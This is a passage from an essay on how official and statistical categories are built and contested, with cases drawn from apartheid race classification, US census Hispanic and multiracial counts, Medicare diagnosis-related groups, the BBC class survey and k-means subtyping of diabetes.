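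Other people left their category without formally applying. A light-skinned person might find a job where nobody checked identity cards closely, move to a mixed neighbourhood and join a white church. Over time, these steps built a record of general acceptance that could support a formal claim. Passing as white often meant avoiding relatives. Some families called their darker members "window lookers" because they would look into a shop window to avoid greeting a brother or sister who was passing.

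The government changed the rules in response. In one case David Wong, who was born in China to Chinese parents, obtained a white identity card because his white neighbours in Durban swore that they accepted him as white. After an outcry in parliament, an amendment made a person's own statement about their descent decisive. This resembles Hacking's looping effect, although people had changed their tactics more than their sense of who they were. *The Book of Life* (2014), a study of the population register, reports that the criterion moved from community acceptance in the early 1950s to documented descent in the late 1960s. A twelve-minute judgment about a parent could then presumably settle a child's race, and an official reading the file would have seen only the result.

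People's classifications in the register could still change. In 1984 the government reclassified 795 people, 518 of them from coloured to white. One jazz musician in Cape Town was reclassified for the fifth time at the age of fifty, which finally allowed him to live legally with his wife and children.

Sandra Laing's life is Bowker and Star's best-known example of torque. Her parents were white, but she had dark skin. In 1966, when she was ten, her boarding school expelled her and officials reclassified her as coloured. She could legally keep living with her family only as a registered servant. Her parents appealed, and after two years she was officially white again, but white parents still did not want her in school with their children. As an adult she lived with a black man and applied for another reclassification so that they could live together legally.

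Bowker and Star say they deliberately chose extreme cases. People on the borders between categories show how officials made decisions, but studying them can mislead readers about where most of the harm fell. A Zulu miner whose classification nobody ever disputed did not experience this kind of torque, because officials thought the category fitted him. He still could not live or work where he wanted.

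The categories outlasted apartheid. Posel, Hyslop and Nieftagodien describe how scholars who detested the categories went on using them in inverted commas, because people's lives had been organised around them. Governments since 1994 have used the same categories for redress. *How post-apartheid South Africa inherited the logic it claims to reject*, an opinion piece in Daily Friend, objects that the state still treats race as a bureaucratic fact, with one box per person. The objection has some merit, but the inequalities that the old classification produced are real, and they are hard to measure or correct without asking who was in which group.

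### How "Hispanic" became an American category

Mexican Americans in the United States rejected one racial category before others campaigned for a new one. *The Invention of Hispanics* (Gonzalez, 2019), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that the 1930 census treated "Mexican" as a race and that community leaders protested until the government changed the classification back to white. The 1960 census still grouped Latin American immigrants with European Americans as white.

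By the 1970s, being officially classified as white had become a disadvantage. Mora's *Making Hispanics* uses archives, oral histories and interviews to show how activists, officials and media executives established the category "Hispanic" in the 1970s and 1980s. Activists complained that they could not present their constituents as an underrepresented minority while they were counted as white. A separate count would give activists figures to take to the government. The separate count also gave organisations such as the National Council of La Raza a reason to speak for Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans together.

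Pacific Standard's *Where Did ‘Hispanics’ Come From?* explains that Univision and other Spanish-language networks wanted to attract advertisers, and one broad category suited them better than several national ones. The Census Bureau's motive was probably more defensive. Starr and Pao (2024) point out in *The Multiracial Complication* that the bureau protects its independence partly by satisfying advocacy groups before they take their complaints to politicians. Their point is about racial statistics in general, but it fits the 1970s well.

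A summary of Mora's research from SAGE Sociology (2014) divides the process into two stages. Officials and activists first negotiated what the category would mean, then worked together to popularise it. The second stage mattered because a census category has little effect if the people it is meant for don't recognise themselves in it. The bureau's allies could reach these people through community organisations and television.

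In 1987 some social scientists still considered it "culturally demeaning and conceptually indefensible" to put Cubans, Puerto Ricans and Mexicans under one label. De la Garza and Yang, who quote this criticism, report that a shared political identity had nevertheless emerged by the mid-2000s. They connect it with communities where people of several nationalities lived together and turned their attention from their home countries to American politics. These conditions could have produced a common identity even without a census category. However, long-term studies suggested that only about a quarter of the second generation tended to adopt a pan-ethnic identity.

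Leaving the Hispanic category was much easier than leaving a South African racial category. It required no physical examination, and a person who no longer felt Hispanic could say so on the form. Many descendants of Latin American immigrants did, particularly if they no longer spoke Spanish. In 2020, however, the Census Bureau began to recode people as Hispanic if they answered that they were not Hispanic but wrote down a Latin American origin under the question on race.

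### The multiracial count in the 2020 census

The same procedure had a much larger effect on the count of multiracial Americans. Their share of the population rose from 2.9% in the 2010 census to 10.2% in 2020. The bureau's annual American Community Survey had estimated the share at 3.4% in 2019.

The federal government first issued standard racial categories in 1977, with a warning that they were not scientific. People could choose only one race until a 1997 revision allowed them to mark several, and about 2% did so in the 2000 census. The 2020 form added a space under "white" and "black" for people's origins. The Census Bureau considered up to six origins per person and added another race if any of them did not belong to the race the person had marked. Someone who marked only "white" and wrote "Argentina" was counted as white and "some other race", and a white immigrant who wrote "South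 Africa" was counted as white and black.

Officials had decided which origins went with which race, and a computer applied their decisions to the forms. The computer used a coding rule rather than a learned model, but the case is still relevant to learned categories because the program placed people in a group they had not chosen, without telling them.

Starr and Pao argue that most of the increase was an illusion, and cite age as one piece of evidence. If more people were being born to parents of different races, or coming to think of themselves as multiracial, the count should have risen fastest among the young, as it did between 2000 and 2010. From 2010 to 2020 it rose fastest among the old. It grew by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and it is hard to believe that so many of them had changed how they thought of themselves.

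They also compared the American Community Survey of 2019 with that of 2021, when the bureau was using the new method there too. Two years is little time for the population itself to change. The number of Hispanics counted as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number counted as white and some other race grew roughly eightfold. Among people with ancestry in Kenya, South Africa or Zimbabwe, the group counted as white alone shrank sharply and the group counted as both black and white grew sharply. The numbers were small, but the shift is what the rule would produce.

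The evidence is strong but indirect. The bureau has not released the full answers from the 2020 forms, so Starr and Pao used a separate survey question about ancestry as a substitute for what people wrote under race. They also cannot fully separate the effect of the recoding from that of the new form, which prompted people to mention origins. They can show that the change of method explains most of the rise, but not the exact share.

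When the bureau published the figures in 2021, it said the new method better captured how people identify themselves, and acknowledged that some of the growth probably came from the change. This defence has some merit. A person who marks "white" and then writes "English, German and Cherokee" has given the bureau more information than the checkbox alone provides, and some such people may well consider themselves mixed. But the bureau had said in 1994 that its data recorded the race with which people most closely identified, and a distant Cherokee ancestor or a birthplace in Johannesburg is a poor guide to that.

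William Frey, a demographer at the Brookings Institution, said in ABC News' *Multiracial boom in 2020 census was mostly an illusion, researchers say* that the matter was not "that big of a deal" for most users of the data. But states use census data on race to redraw electoral districts, and federal agencies use them to enforce civil rights law and distribute money. Since 2000 the government has counted a person who is white and one minority race as a member of the minority for legal purposes. Under the new rule, somebody who marked only "white" could be reclassified as multiracial and then counted as black for those purposes.

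The *Washington Post* also used the figures, reporting that the number of people who identified as white alone had shrunk for the first time since 1790, although much of the decline came from the recoding. Pollsters adjust their samples to match the census, often without knowing that the Census Bureau now assigns race differently than their own questionnaires do. The people who were recoded could hardly object, because nobody had told them. They might have avoided it by leaving the origin line blank, but they had no reason to think of it.

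As of 2026, the 2020 census is still the latest full count, and the next is due in 2030. Researchers had been asking the Census Bureau since 2021 to process the 2020 answers by the 2010 method, but ABC News reported in January 2025 that it had not done so. In 2024 the government revised its race standards again, combining race and Hispanic ethnicity in one question and adding a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African origin.

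The combined question may make the multiracial count even harder to interpret. In a 2015 trial, about 70% of Hispanics marked only "Hispanic" when the question listed it alongside the races. The other 30% belong in "two or more" if that category includes anyone who marks Hispanic and something else, but if it includes only people who mark two of the older racial categories, the figure is 5.5%. Starr and Pao note that the bureau could push the multiracial count above its 2020 level, bring it back towards its 2010 level, or drop it from the main tables, depending on how it tabulates the answers and whether it keeps recoding them.

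### What archives can and cannot show

Historical records are most useful for establishing the order of events. They show that South African officials tightened the test of race after people had learned to satisfy it, and that the League of Nations used figures on illness before those figures were comparable. Records can also show who benefited from a category and who reused it, as Mora's work does for the activists and broadcasters.

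Thin records make it harder to establish why categories were included in the ICD. Bowker reports that the papers behind each revision were destroyed once the new edition appeared, though he and Star later found some in official archives and participants' filing cabinets. Part of his account still relies on the finished list, inferring from a heading for railway suicides that the railways wanted one. This is plausible, but a committee can also include a heading because one member wanted it.

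The larger difficulty is that nobody knows what would have happened without the category. South Africa had racial laws long before the Population Registration Act of 1950. The South African Institute of Race Relations, which opposed the government's treatment of borderline cases, said that the Act itself had not affected most people's circumstances. Black South Africans would very likely have suffered severe discrimination under some other system of identification. In the United States, the growing Latin American population might have formed a common political identity without the census category, or it might have remained a set of national groups.

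A sudden change in procedure sometimes provides a partial substitute. The Dutch reform of 1927 changed how officials recorded deaths, presumably without changing how people died, so the jump in recorded syphilis deaths gives a rough idea of how many the old certificates had concealed. The 2020 census could provide a better substitute, because the bureau still holds the answers and could code them by the old rule. This would show how many people the recoding moved to a different category, but not how newspapers, courts and voters would have behaved if they had never heard of a multiracial boom.

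## Two statistical groupings that entered public life: hospital payment groups and the seven British classes

The payment groups for American hospital cases and the seven classes of the British public came partly from statistical programs, unlike the categories of disease and race. In both projects, researchers started from records of individuals, used a statistical procedure to generate possible boundaries, and then decided which boundaries made sense. Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has used the hospital groups to set payments since October 1983. The BBC announced the British classes in April 2013, and by the end of 2014 more than nine million people had used its website to find out which class they were in.

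### How a team at Yale divided hospital patients

A hospital that mostly repairs broken hips will keep its patients longer than one that mostly removes tonsils, even if the first has better managers. A fair comparison has to allow for the kinds of patients each one treats. Robert Fetter and John Thompson's team at Yale University worked on this problem from the late 1960s. In 1980, Fetter, Shin and colleagues published 383 patient groups in *Case mix definition by diagnosis-related groups*. Each group was meant to contain patients who were medically similar and stayed in hospital for a similar time. The paper already listed payment as a possible use, along with budgeting and regional planning.

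The team used AUTOGRP, an interactive program that divided a set of cases in different ways and showed users the results. *Diagnosis Related Groups (DRGs) and the Medicare Program* (1983), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the procedure. The data covered about 500,000 patients, most of them from New Jersey. The team removed deaths, coding errors and extremely long stays because it wanted to describe typical patients. Doctors sorted the remaining records into 83 broad categories, such as pneumonia. Within each category, the team looked for a characteristic that would divide the patients into groups with more similar lengths of stay. It considered age, surgery, secondary diagnoses and sex, though sex made little difference.

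In an invented example of how a split works, six pneumonia patients stay in hospital for 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 13 days, an average of 8. Subtracting 8 from each stay, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 64, a measure of how much the stays vary. The first three patients are under 65 and the others are older. The younger patients average 5 days, and their squared differences from 5 add up to 2. The older patients average 11 days, and their squared differences from 11 add up to 8. Splitting by age therefore reduces the total from 64 to 10, or by 84%. If the men stayed for 4, 9 and 11 days and the women for 5, 6 and 13, both sexes would average 8 days, and splitting by sex would leave the total at 64.

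The doctors on the team could reject a split that worked statistically. For example, if pneumonia patients admitted on Fridays stayed longer because nobody was discharged at the weekend, dividing pneumonia by day of admission might reduce the variation in length of stay, but a doctor would presumably object that the day does not distinguish one kind of pneumonia from another. The team stopped dividing a category when another split would reduce the variation too little, make no medical sense, or produce too many groups or very small ones. Unlike clustering, this method predicts an outcome, length of stay, so its groups are good only to the extent that length of stay measures what a patient needs.

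The groups were uneven. The team divided fractures into as many as 13 groups but put heart attacks in just one. Critics complained that one group combined hip replacements, bone biopsies and spinal fusions. When 38 experts reviewed the original groups, they identified 37 that were likely to contain patients who didn't belong there.

A revised set of 467 groups followed in 1982, and OTA found little resemblance between it and the earlier set. It was based on a national sample, and doctors had much more influence over it. Panels of experts started from 23 broad categories, mostly organ systems, and usually separated surgical patients from the rest first. They divided heart attacks into three groups, depending on complications and whether the patient survived, and reduced six groups for asthma and bronchitis to three. They also distinguished minor complications from substantial ones, which were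 those likely to add at least a day to the stay in at least 75% of cases.

Medicare adopted these groups, which were shaped more by medical judgment than the 1980 groups were. They don't seem to have fitted the data any better. In Medicare records from 1979, patients' costs varied about as much within the new groups as within the old ones.

### Why Medicare wanted groups

Medicare's spending on hospital care rose from about $3 billion in 1967 to more than $33 billion in 1982. Until October 1982 it repaid hospitals most of what they spent on its patients, so they had little reason to economise. A fixed payment for each patient would give them a reason. But if the payment were the same for everyone, hospitals would make the most money by treating people who were not very ill, so Medicare needed different prices for different kinds of patient.

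OTA compared several ways of defining those kinds. In a study of six conditions, the Severity of Illness Index produced groups whose patients had more similar costs than patients within the Yale groups did. But the index required a trained rater to read each patient's medical record and make a judgment. The Yale groups needed only the diagnoses, procedures and personal details that hospitals already recorded when a patient left. OTA concluded that the Yale groups were the best measure available, but that nobody had adequately evaluated how well they measured patients' needs.

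Bowker and Star would have expected this outcome, since the chosen system was the one that fitted the existing paperwork. The choice was still reasonable, because a more accurate index that few hospitals could apply consistently might have produced worse payments, and its raters might have been tempted to exaggerate.

A group's average could be a poor guide to an individual patient's stay. In a sample of 12 common groups in New Jersey, 13.6% of patients stayed more than twice as long as their group's average. Some of this roughness was useful, though, because a payment group has to be coarse enough for a hospital to lose money on an unusually expensive patient. OTA warned against letting the groups multiply, because if Medicare created a new one for every costly technique, it would soon be paying hospitals whatever they spent again.

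### What happened once the groups set the price

*Medicare short-stay hospital services by diagnosis-related groups*, published by Viola Latta and Charles Helbing in 1991, reviews the first years of the system and explains how it works. A doctor writes down the patient's diagnoses and any surgery. Hospital staff translate these into codes from the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, and a program called Grouper uses the codes to assign one payment group. Each group has a weight. A case in a group with a weight of 2 should cost twice as much to treat as the average case, and in 1988 a heart transplant had a weight of nearly 12. Medicare multiplies the weight by a standard amount, then adjusts for the hospital's circumstances and for exceptionally long or expensive stays. Latta and Helbing call assigning the group "tantamount" to making the payment.

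The largest shifts between groups came in the first two years, from 1983 to 1985. The number of Medicare patients leaving hospital also fell, from 11.55 million to 10.33 million, the first decline in the programme's history. The fall was a surprise because a fixed payment per case gives hospitals a reason to admit more people, as OTA had pointed out before the system began. Many patients were instead being treated without a hospital stay. Cases in the group for eye lens operations fell from 438,675 in 1983 to 26,655 in 1988.

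As coding changed, the number of cases in a group called "other factors influencing health status" fell from 150,035 in 1983 to 5,365 in 1988. Medicare's administrators considered only about 50 of the group's nearly 450 diagnoses suitable as the main reason for a hospital stay, but hospitals kept using the others. The administrators therefore reprogrammed Grouper to reject the unsuitable diagnoses, had every case reviewed and cut the group's weight sharply. Many cases then moved to other groups, and Latta and Helbing say the hospitals gained financially from this.

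Some of this was probably more accurate coding. Upcoding means describing a patient so that the case falls into a better-paid group than it should. The two are hard to distinguish in national totals, because a hospital that records a previously overlooked case of diabetes and one that exaggerates a mild case both add the same code. The groups also kept changing. One group for gynaecological operations grew from 180 cases to 27,775, but Medicare had redefined it four times and moved 57 more procedures into it.

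Rule changes could also make a code more valuable. In many of the 1982 groups, being 70 or older counted the same as having a substantial complication. By 1988 Medicare had removed age limits from about 185 of its 477 groups. A 75-year-old who would once have qualified for a better-paid group by age alone now qualified only if someone recorded a complication, so even honest hospitals had a new reason to look for one.

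### Prices that learn from the hospitals they pay

In 1986 Congress required Medicare to adjust the payment groups' weights every year. Medicare calculates them from the latest charges, which come from hospitals already responding to the groups.

Suppose that pneumonia patients cost an average of $10,000 with complications and $6,000 without, that Medicare pays hospitals these amounts, and that there are 100 patients in each group. Hospitals then start recording complications for 20 patients in the cheaper group, who cost $7,000 each. Medicare pays $80,000 more that year for the same care. The next year, it recalculates the averages. The better-paid group now has 120 patients and an average cost of $9,500, while the other has 80 patients and an average of $5,750. Both averages have fallen, although nobody's treatment has become cheaper, because the 20 patients cost more than the average in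 their old group and less than the average in their new one.

A small hospital that has not changed its coding, with half its patients in each group, would now receive an average of $7,625 per patient instead of $8,000. The easiest way for it to recover the difference is to record more complications too. The numbers are invented and Medicare's real calculation is more complex, but the example shows how recalibration can take back what hospitals gain from upcoding and still put pressure on hospitals that have not upcoded.

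New Jersey, which began paying some of its hospitals by these groups in 1980, had a more elaborate feedback loop. It set each hospital's price for a group partly from the hospital's own costs and partly from the state average. The more alike the costs of a group's patients were across the state, the more weight the average carried. As OTA noted, if hospitals standardised their treatment, the variation would shrink and the average would carry more weight in later years. That would give hospitals another reason to bring their costs closer to the average. Payment by group could thus make a group more uniform, and so easier to defend as a real kind of case. But the state was short of staff and money, and in 1983 it was still using costs from 1979, so this feedback had barely begun.

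Length of stay, the measure the Yale team had used to form the groups, also changed. Average stays fell between 1983 and 1988 in 20 of the 22 broad categories that Latta and Helbing examined. Shorter stays would be expected when a hospital receives the same amount for five days as for eight. But medicine was also changing, and no comparable set of Medicare hospitals remained under the old rules.

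### The case for the payment groups

The strongest argument for the payment groups is that the previous system also influenced hospitals, by rewarding them for spending more. Payment by the day encourages long stays, and controls on the price of each service encourage more services. Since hospitals would respond to any payment rule, Medicare could at least choose one that made them consider whether another test was worth the money.

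The rules were also public. The government published each year's changes to the groups, and a doctor could understand why a patient belonged in one. Regular revision allowed Medicare to correct mistakes, as it did with the group for "other factors". A 1991 article, *Diagnosis Related Groups*, credits the system with saving Medicare more than $50 billion on hospital payments through 1990, and reports that more than 20 countries had adopted similar systems or were developing them. The savings estimate depends on a guess about what Medicare would otherwise have spent, and others may have paid some of what Medicare saved. Even a fraction of $50 billion would be a considerable achievement, though, because the groups fitted many patients rather badly.

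### Seven classes from a web survey

The BBC approached the sociologist Mike Savage about a survey that would let people learn about class and find their own place in it. Unlike the hospital payment groups, the British project was not meant to control a budget. British official statistics assign people to classes by their occupation and terms of employment. Savage and his colleagues preferred the approach of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people draw advantages from three kinds of capital: economic (income and wealth), cultural (tastes and education) and social (whom they know).

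The survey opened in January 2011 and had 161,400 completed questionnaires by July (Savage, Devine and colleagues, 2013, *A New Model of Social Class?*). Respondents answered questions about their household income, savings, house value, musical tastes, leisure and food. They also reported whether they knew anyone in each of 37 occupations, which the researchers used to calculate the number and status of their contacts. Well-educated people were heavily overrepresented. Weighting could not correct this, because the few respondents in routine jobs had more cultural and social capital than other people in such jobs. The BBC therefore paid for a face-to-face survey of 1,026 people, chosen to match the population.

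Latent class analysis, the search for hidden groups behind people's answers, produced seven classes. Devine and Snee (2015), in *Doing the Great British Class Survey*, compare their shares in the two surveys:

| Class | Web survey | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 22% | 6% |
| Established middle class | 43% | 25% |
| Technical middle class | 10% | 6% |
| New affluent workers | 6% | 15% |
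| Emergent service workers | 17% | 19% |
| Traditional working class | 2% | 14% |
| Precariat | under 1% | 15% |

The precariat had very little capital of any kind, and hardly any of its members had answered the BBC's questions online. The researchers had chosen the name to avoid "underclass". Guy Standing, an academic who had done much to popularise the term, wrote to the *Guardian* to object to how they used it.

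The BBC's "class calculator" reduced the survey to five questions. Devine and Snee acknowledge that it put substantial numbers of people in a different class than the full model would have. Many users assumed that the five questions were the whole study, and some dismissed the research because they disliked their result.

### How firm were the seven classes?

In *The Great British Class Fiasco*, the sociologist Colin Mills argues that the famous web survey contributed almost nothing to the seven classes. The statistical model combined the 1,026 people in the national sample with all 161,400 web responses, which were weighted to count together as one additional person. He also argues that the number of classes depended on the size of the national sample. This kind of model detects finer differences in a larger sample, so the same method would have found more classes if applied to more people.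 Mills puts the true size of the elite anywhere between 3% and 9% of the population.

Mills also objects that several classes look like stages of life. The average member of the "traditional working class" was 66, and 30% of the class worked or had once worked in professional or managerial jobs. The elite were on average eleven years older than the established middle class, with more savings and more expensive houses but similar tastes and friends. Emergent service workers went to gigs and the gym, and would presumably leave their class when they had children. Mills also asks what the classes are meant to explain. They can't explain differences in taste, because they are partly defined by taste. A market researcher can at least justify a customer segment by showing that it predicts what people buy.

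In *On social class, anno 2014*, Savage, Devine and colleagues (2015) reply that the seven classes are "not ontological or structural entities" but a tool for thinking about where the important divisions lie. They think the most important division is now between a small, wealthy elite and everyone else, rather than between the middle and working classes. They defend the role of age because older people do own more property. They also cite research showing that 57-year-olds in the top occupational classes earn slightly less than 46-year-olds, so age alone would not explain the elite's higher income.

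The reply also includes the figures Mills had asked for. The researchers compared models using a measure that penalises extra classes, with lower scores being better. Seven classes scored 12,992, six 13,176, eight 13,021 and nine 12,997. Seven is clearly better than six but only just better than nine, and the researchers add that they found the eight- and nine-class versions hard to interpret. The seven-class model had an estimated classification error of 21.7%, so about one person in five would be put in the wrong class if everyone were assigned to their most likely one.

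Seven was a defensible choice for this sample, but these figures give no reason to think Britain has seven classes rather than nine. Savage and colleagues say they would accept later analysis that rejected the classes altogether. Medicare could not have accepted a similar rejection of its payment groups so easily once hospitals' income depended on them.

### Theatre tickets and a street party

Demand for London theatre tickets rose by an average of 191% in the week after the calculator launched, the researchers report in the introduction to their later book, which is reproduced in Free Psychotherapy Network's *BBC Great British Class Survey 2011*. The calculator treated theatre-going as a sign of cultural capital, and people apparently responded by deciding to go out more, which would be a looping effect within days.

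The figure and the explanation both come from a spokesperson for Seatwave, which ComRes' *Ticketmaster Ticket resale polling* (2014) lists among the main ticket resale websites. Seatwave could not explain the rise until it noticed the date of the calculator's launch. The calculator may have caused the rise, but it launched three days after Easter Sunday, and the story doesn't compare that week with the same week in other years. Demand on one resale website is also a poor guide to how many people go to the theatre. BroadwayWorld's *West End Ticket Sales Hit New High in 2013* (2014) reports that attendance at London theatres rose by 4% over the whole year. That rise could include a brief surge, but it is too small to reflect a lasting change in the habits of millions of people. Anyone who wanted a higher class could also have ticked the box for theatre without buying a ticket.

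The Space Hijackers, an activist group, provided better evidence that people took up the names when they held an "Emergent Service Workers' Party" outside Google's London offices to protest against low pay and long hours. Nobody could have held a party for emergent service workers before 2013, because the class did not have a name. But the activists were using the label as a joke with a serious point, which is different from coming to think of themselves as emergent service workers.

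The publicity also brought in more survey responses. Savage, Cunningham and colleagues, who give the figure of nine million users, put the final total at more than 325,000, about twice the original number. The newcomers knew, or could easily have known, what the classes were and which answers led to them. This knowledge could have distorted a new model in the same way as Medicare's charge data. The newcomers' profile was much like that of the first respondents, with 26% in the elite, compared with 22%. Because both groups had chosen to take part, the comparison can't show whether anybody had changed their tastes or answers.

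In *Social class, wealth and multidimensional inequalities*, Savage (2025), the survey's leading author, attributes its appeal to the combination of three things: dissatisfaction with defining class by occupation alone, the growing importance of wealth and property, and the ways class is bound up with race and gender. He argues that the survey undercut the occupational models and offered a template for later research. Even if he is entirely right, this influence on sociologists would not make the seven classes binding on anyone else.

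### Payment and publicity compared

The payment groups meet the first two conditions for a binding category. A hospital's income depends on them, and they less directly affect how long patients stay and where they are treated. State programmes, private insurers and other countries built their own payment systems on the idea. The seven classes seem to have had no such consequences. No government office, employer or lender appears to have used them to make decisions, and official statistics kept using occupation. Devine and Snee say the researchers never intended the classes to replace the official scheme.

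People could leave one of the British classes with one click, or simply ignore it. The payment groups are harder to assess on this condition because they bind hospitals and patients differently. A hospital can move a case to another group by changing its codes, or avoid the groups by treating the patient as an outpatient, but it can escape the system entirely only by giving up its Medicare patients. The patient has even less say, because the doctor and the coding staff supply the facts that determine her group, and she usually has no reason to know that it exists.

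The practice of paying by group has lasted, but the individual payment groups have not lasted particularly well. The 1982 revision discarded most of the original 383, and Medicare went on splitting, merging and redefining their successors. Regular revision probably helped the practice last, because critics who found a bad group could ask Medicare to repair it without asking it to give up the system. The seven classes lasted in a weaker sense. A year after the launch, the calculator still had at least 5,000 page views a week, but nothing depended on the classes.

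In these two cases, payment did far more than publicity to make the categories binding. The comparison is imperfect because Medicare's groups were backed by law as well as money, and they classified hospital stays, about which few people have strong feelings. Publicity can matter more when a category needs people to identify with it, as "Hispanic" did when broadcasters and community organisations promoted it. It can also make a category easier to resist. The BBC's users could see the five questions, change their answers and laugh at the result, and newspapers and websites published parodies. A bank that quietly bought the calculator's results and charged the precariat more for loans would have made the class binding without any publicity.

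## Replication studies: do the groups exist?

Savage and his colleagues derived Britain's seven classes from a single national sample. Medical researchers, by contrast, have repeated one cluster analysis of diabetes patients in dozens of populations since 2018. In 2026 a team in Norway, Sweden and England repeated a well-known analysis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Both analyses used k-means, which always returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, so finding four groups again may be little evidence that the groups exist.

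### How k-means works

The analyst starts by choosing k, the number of clusters, and putting the variables on a common scale so that those with larger numerical ranges do not dominate. The program picks k provisional centroids, often at random. It assigns each case to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until no case changes cluster. The aim is to minimize the sum of (x − c)² over all cases, where x is a case and c is the centroid of its cluster.

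Suppose eight people score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 on a test. Their average is 4.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 42. An analyst asks for two clusters, and the program happens to start with centroids at 1 and 8. Scores 1 to 4 join the first cluster and 5 to 8 the second. The centroids move to 2.5 and 6.5, no one changes cluster, and the program stops. The squared distances from the centroids now add up to 5 in each cluster, or 10 in all. The two clusters are usually said to "explain" the other 32 of the original 42, which is 76% of the variance.

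That result doesn't show that two groups exist, because the eight people's scores are evenly spaced, with no wider gap between 4 and 5 than between any other neighboring scores. Even with thousands of evenly spread scores, splitting them in half would explain about 75% of the variance.

Different starting centroids can produce different clusters. Starting from centroids at 1 and 4, the program reaches clusters of 1 to 3 and 4 to 8, with centroids at 2 and 6 and the score of 4 exactly halfway between them. If it leaves the 4 in the second cluster, it stops at a total of 12, although 10 was possible. Analysts therefore run the program many times and keep the result with the lowest total.

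The total doesn't show how many clusters there are, because it keeps falling as k rises. It is 4.5 with three clusters and 2 with four. Analysts often plot these totals and look for an "elbow", the point after which adding a cluster reduces the total much less. Here the second cluster reduces the total by 32 and the third by only 5.5, so there is a rather clear elbow at two, even though the data contain no groups.

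### Kleinberg's theorem

A better algorithm would help only up to a point. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg set out three conditions that one might expect of any method for dividing cases into groups by the distances between them:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when inches replace centimetres, does not change the clusters.
- Richness: for every possible way of dividing the cases, some set of distances would lead the method to produce it.
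- Consistency: if members of the same cluster move closer together and different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay as they were.

Kleinberg proved that no method satisfies all three, though *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that he found that a method can satisfy any two. With k fixed at four, k-means does not satisfy richness, because it can never return three or five groups.

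The main reply is that the consistency condition is too strict. If a cluster of 100 patients tightens into two knots of 50, and no distance within the cluster grows, consistency requires the method to keep reporting one cluster, although anyone looking at a plot would see two. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict disappears if a method may return clusters within clusters. Many such methods satisfy versions of all three conditions. They can differ a great deal, but they all preserve clusters that are far enough apart.

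The theorem still allows for real groups, since reasonable methods can agree on groups that have wide gaps between them. Kendell and Jablensky thought such gaps were usually missing in psychiatry, and without them the result depends much more on the method.

### Four kinds of type 2 diabetes

In 2018 Ahlqvist and colleagues published a cluster analysis of 8,980 adults from Scania in southern Sweden who were newly diagnosed with diabetes. They set aside patients with an antibody typical of type 1 diabetes and used k-means to sort the rest into four subtypes of type 2 diabetes. The sorting used age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months), and estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance. Patients with severe insulin-deficient diabetes make too little insulin and have high blood sugar. In severe insulin-resistant diabetes, the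 body makes insulin but responds poorly to it. The researchers called the other two subtypes mild obesity-related and mild age-related diabetes.

These subtypes have a reputation for replicating well, and by one count at least 22 studies covering about 88,000 people have directly reproduced them. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* that researchers have used "replication" to mean three different things. Some assigned their own patients to the nearest of the Swedish centroids. Others ran k-means afresh but fixed the number of clusters at four. Only the remaining studies let the number of clusters vary and so could have found a different number, such as three or six.

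The review cites a survey of 43 replication studies, of which 18 let the number of subtypes vary. Seven of those 18 recovered the four subtypes. The other 11 found different subtypes or failed to find all four.

Seven successful replications out of 18 is a poor record, but some of the failures were not fair tests. Four of the 18 studies lacked the insulin estimates, without which it is hard to identify the insulin-resistant group. But a Danish team used the same procedure and variables as the Swedish researchers, including the insulin estimates, and found three subtypes.

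### Subtypes from patients who do not exist

Aoki, Hamrén and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, tested whether k-means would produce the subtypes in a population that had no subgroups. They generated four datasets of 100,000 virtual patients, drawing each dataset from a single smooth distribution with the same averages and spread as real patients in a drug trial. The datasets differed only in how strongly the variables were correlated. The researchers then ran k-means on each one, setting the number of clusters to four.

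One dataset, with ordinary correlations, yielded all four subtypes. In it, people with high blood sugar on the day of the test also tended to have high HbA1c, heavier people had somewhat more insulin in their blood, and people with high HbA1c were diagnosed somewhat younger. The other three datasets each yielded three of the four. Even the dataset with no correlations built in did so, perhaps partly because both insulin estimates come from the same two blood measurements and so are correlated anyway.

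When Aoki and colleagues strengthened the link between weight and insulin in their model to resemble the one in men, the obesity-related subtype disappeared. That subtype was also missing among the real men in the trial. A model without subgroups therefore reproduced both the pattern in the real data and the absence of this subtype in men.

A plot of the real patients by age at diagnosis, HbA1c and insulin resistance suggests why. The points formed a dense cloud shaped roughly like a tetrahedron, and k-means placed one cluster near each of its four corners. The elbow method pointed to a single cluster in both the real and the virtual data.

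Several of the researchers worked for the drug company AstraZeneca. More importantly, the trial patients had lived with diabetes for an average of 8.7 years and had heart or vascular disease, so they differed from the newly diagnosed Swedes. A simulation can show that ordinary correlations are enough to produce the subtypes, but something else may still produce them in real patients.

### Old centroids, new patients

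The first kind of replication, which assigns new patients to old centroids, is a much weaker test than it looks because it gives every patient a label whatever they score. Suppose that four more people take the test and score 3, 4, 5 and 6. Using the old centroids of 2.5 and 6.5, a researcher puts the first two in the low group and the others in the high group. Both groups reappear, and the low group has the lower average. If low scores are related to illness, the low group will also be sicker. The researcher could then report that the groups replicated and that they predict health, even though the procedure could not have shown that the groups were absent.

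Running k-means again with k fixed at four is a better test, because the centroids can move. The researcher still has to match the new clusters to the old names, and may keep a name for a cluster that has changed considerably. Al-Thani, Zaghlool and colleagues (2025), in *Subtyping of type 2 diabetes from a large Middle Eastern biobank*, clustered 2,687 patients in Qatar and reported finding all four subtypes. Yet the average age at diagnosis was 35 in their "age-related" group, the youngest of the four, and 55 in their "obesity-related" group. In the Swedish data the typical ages were 67 and 49 respectively. When the researchers applied the Swedish centroids instead of their own, more than half of the patients in the two mild groups changed group, and the insulin-resistant share rose from 4% to 11%.

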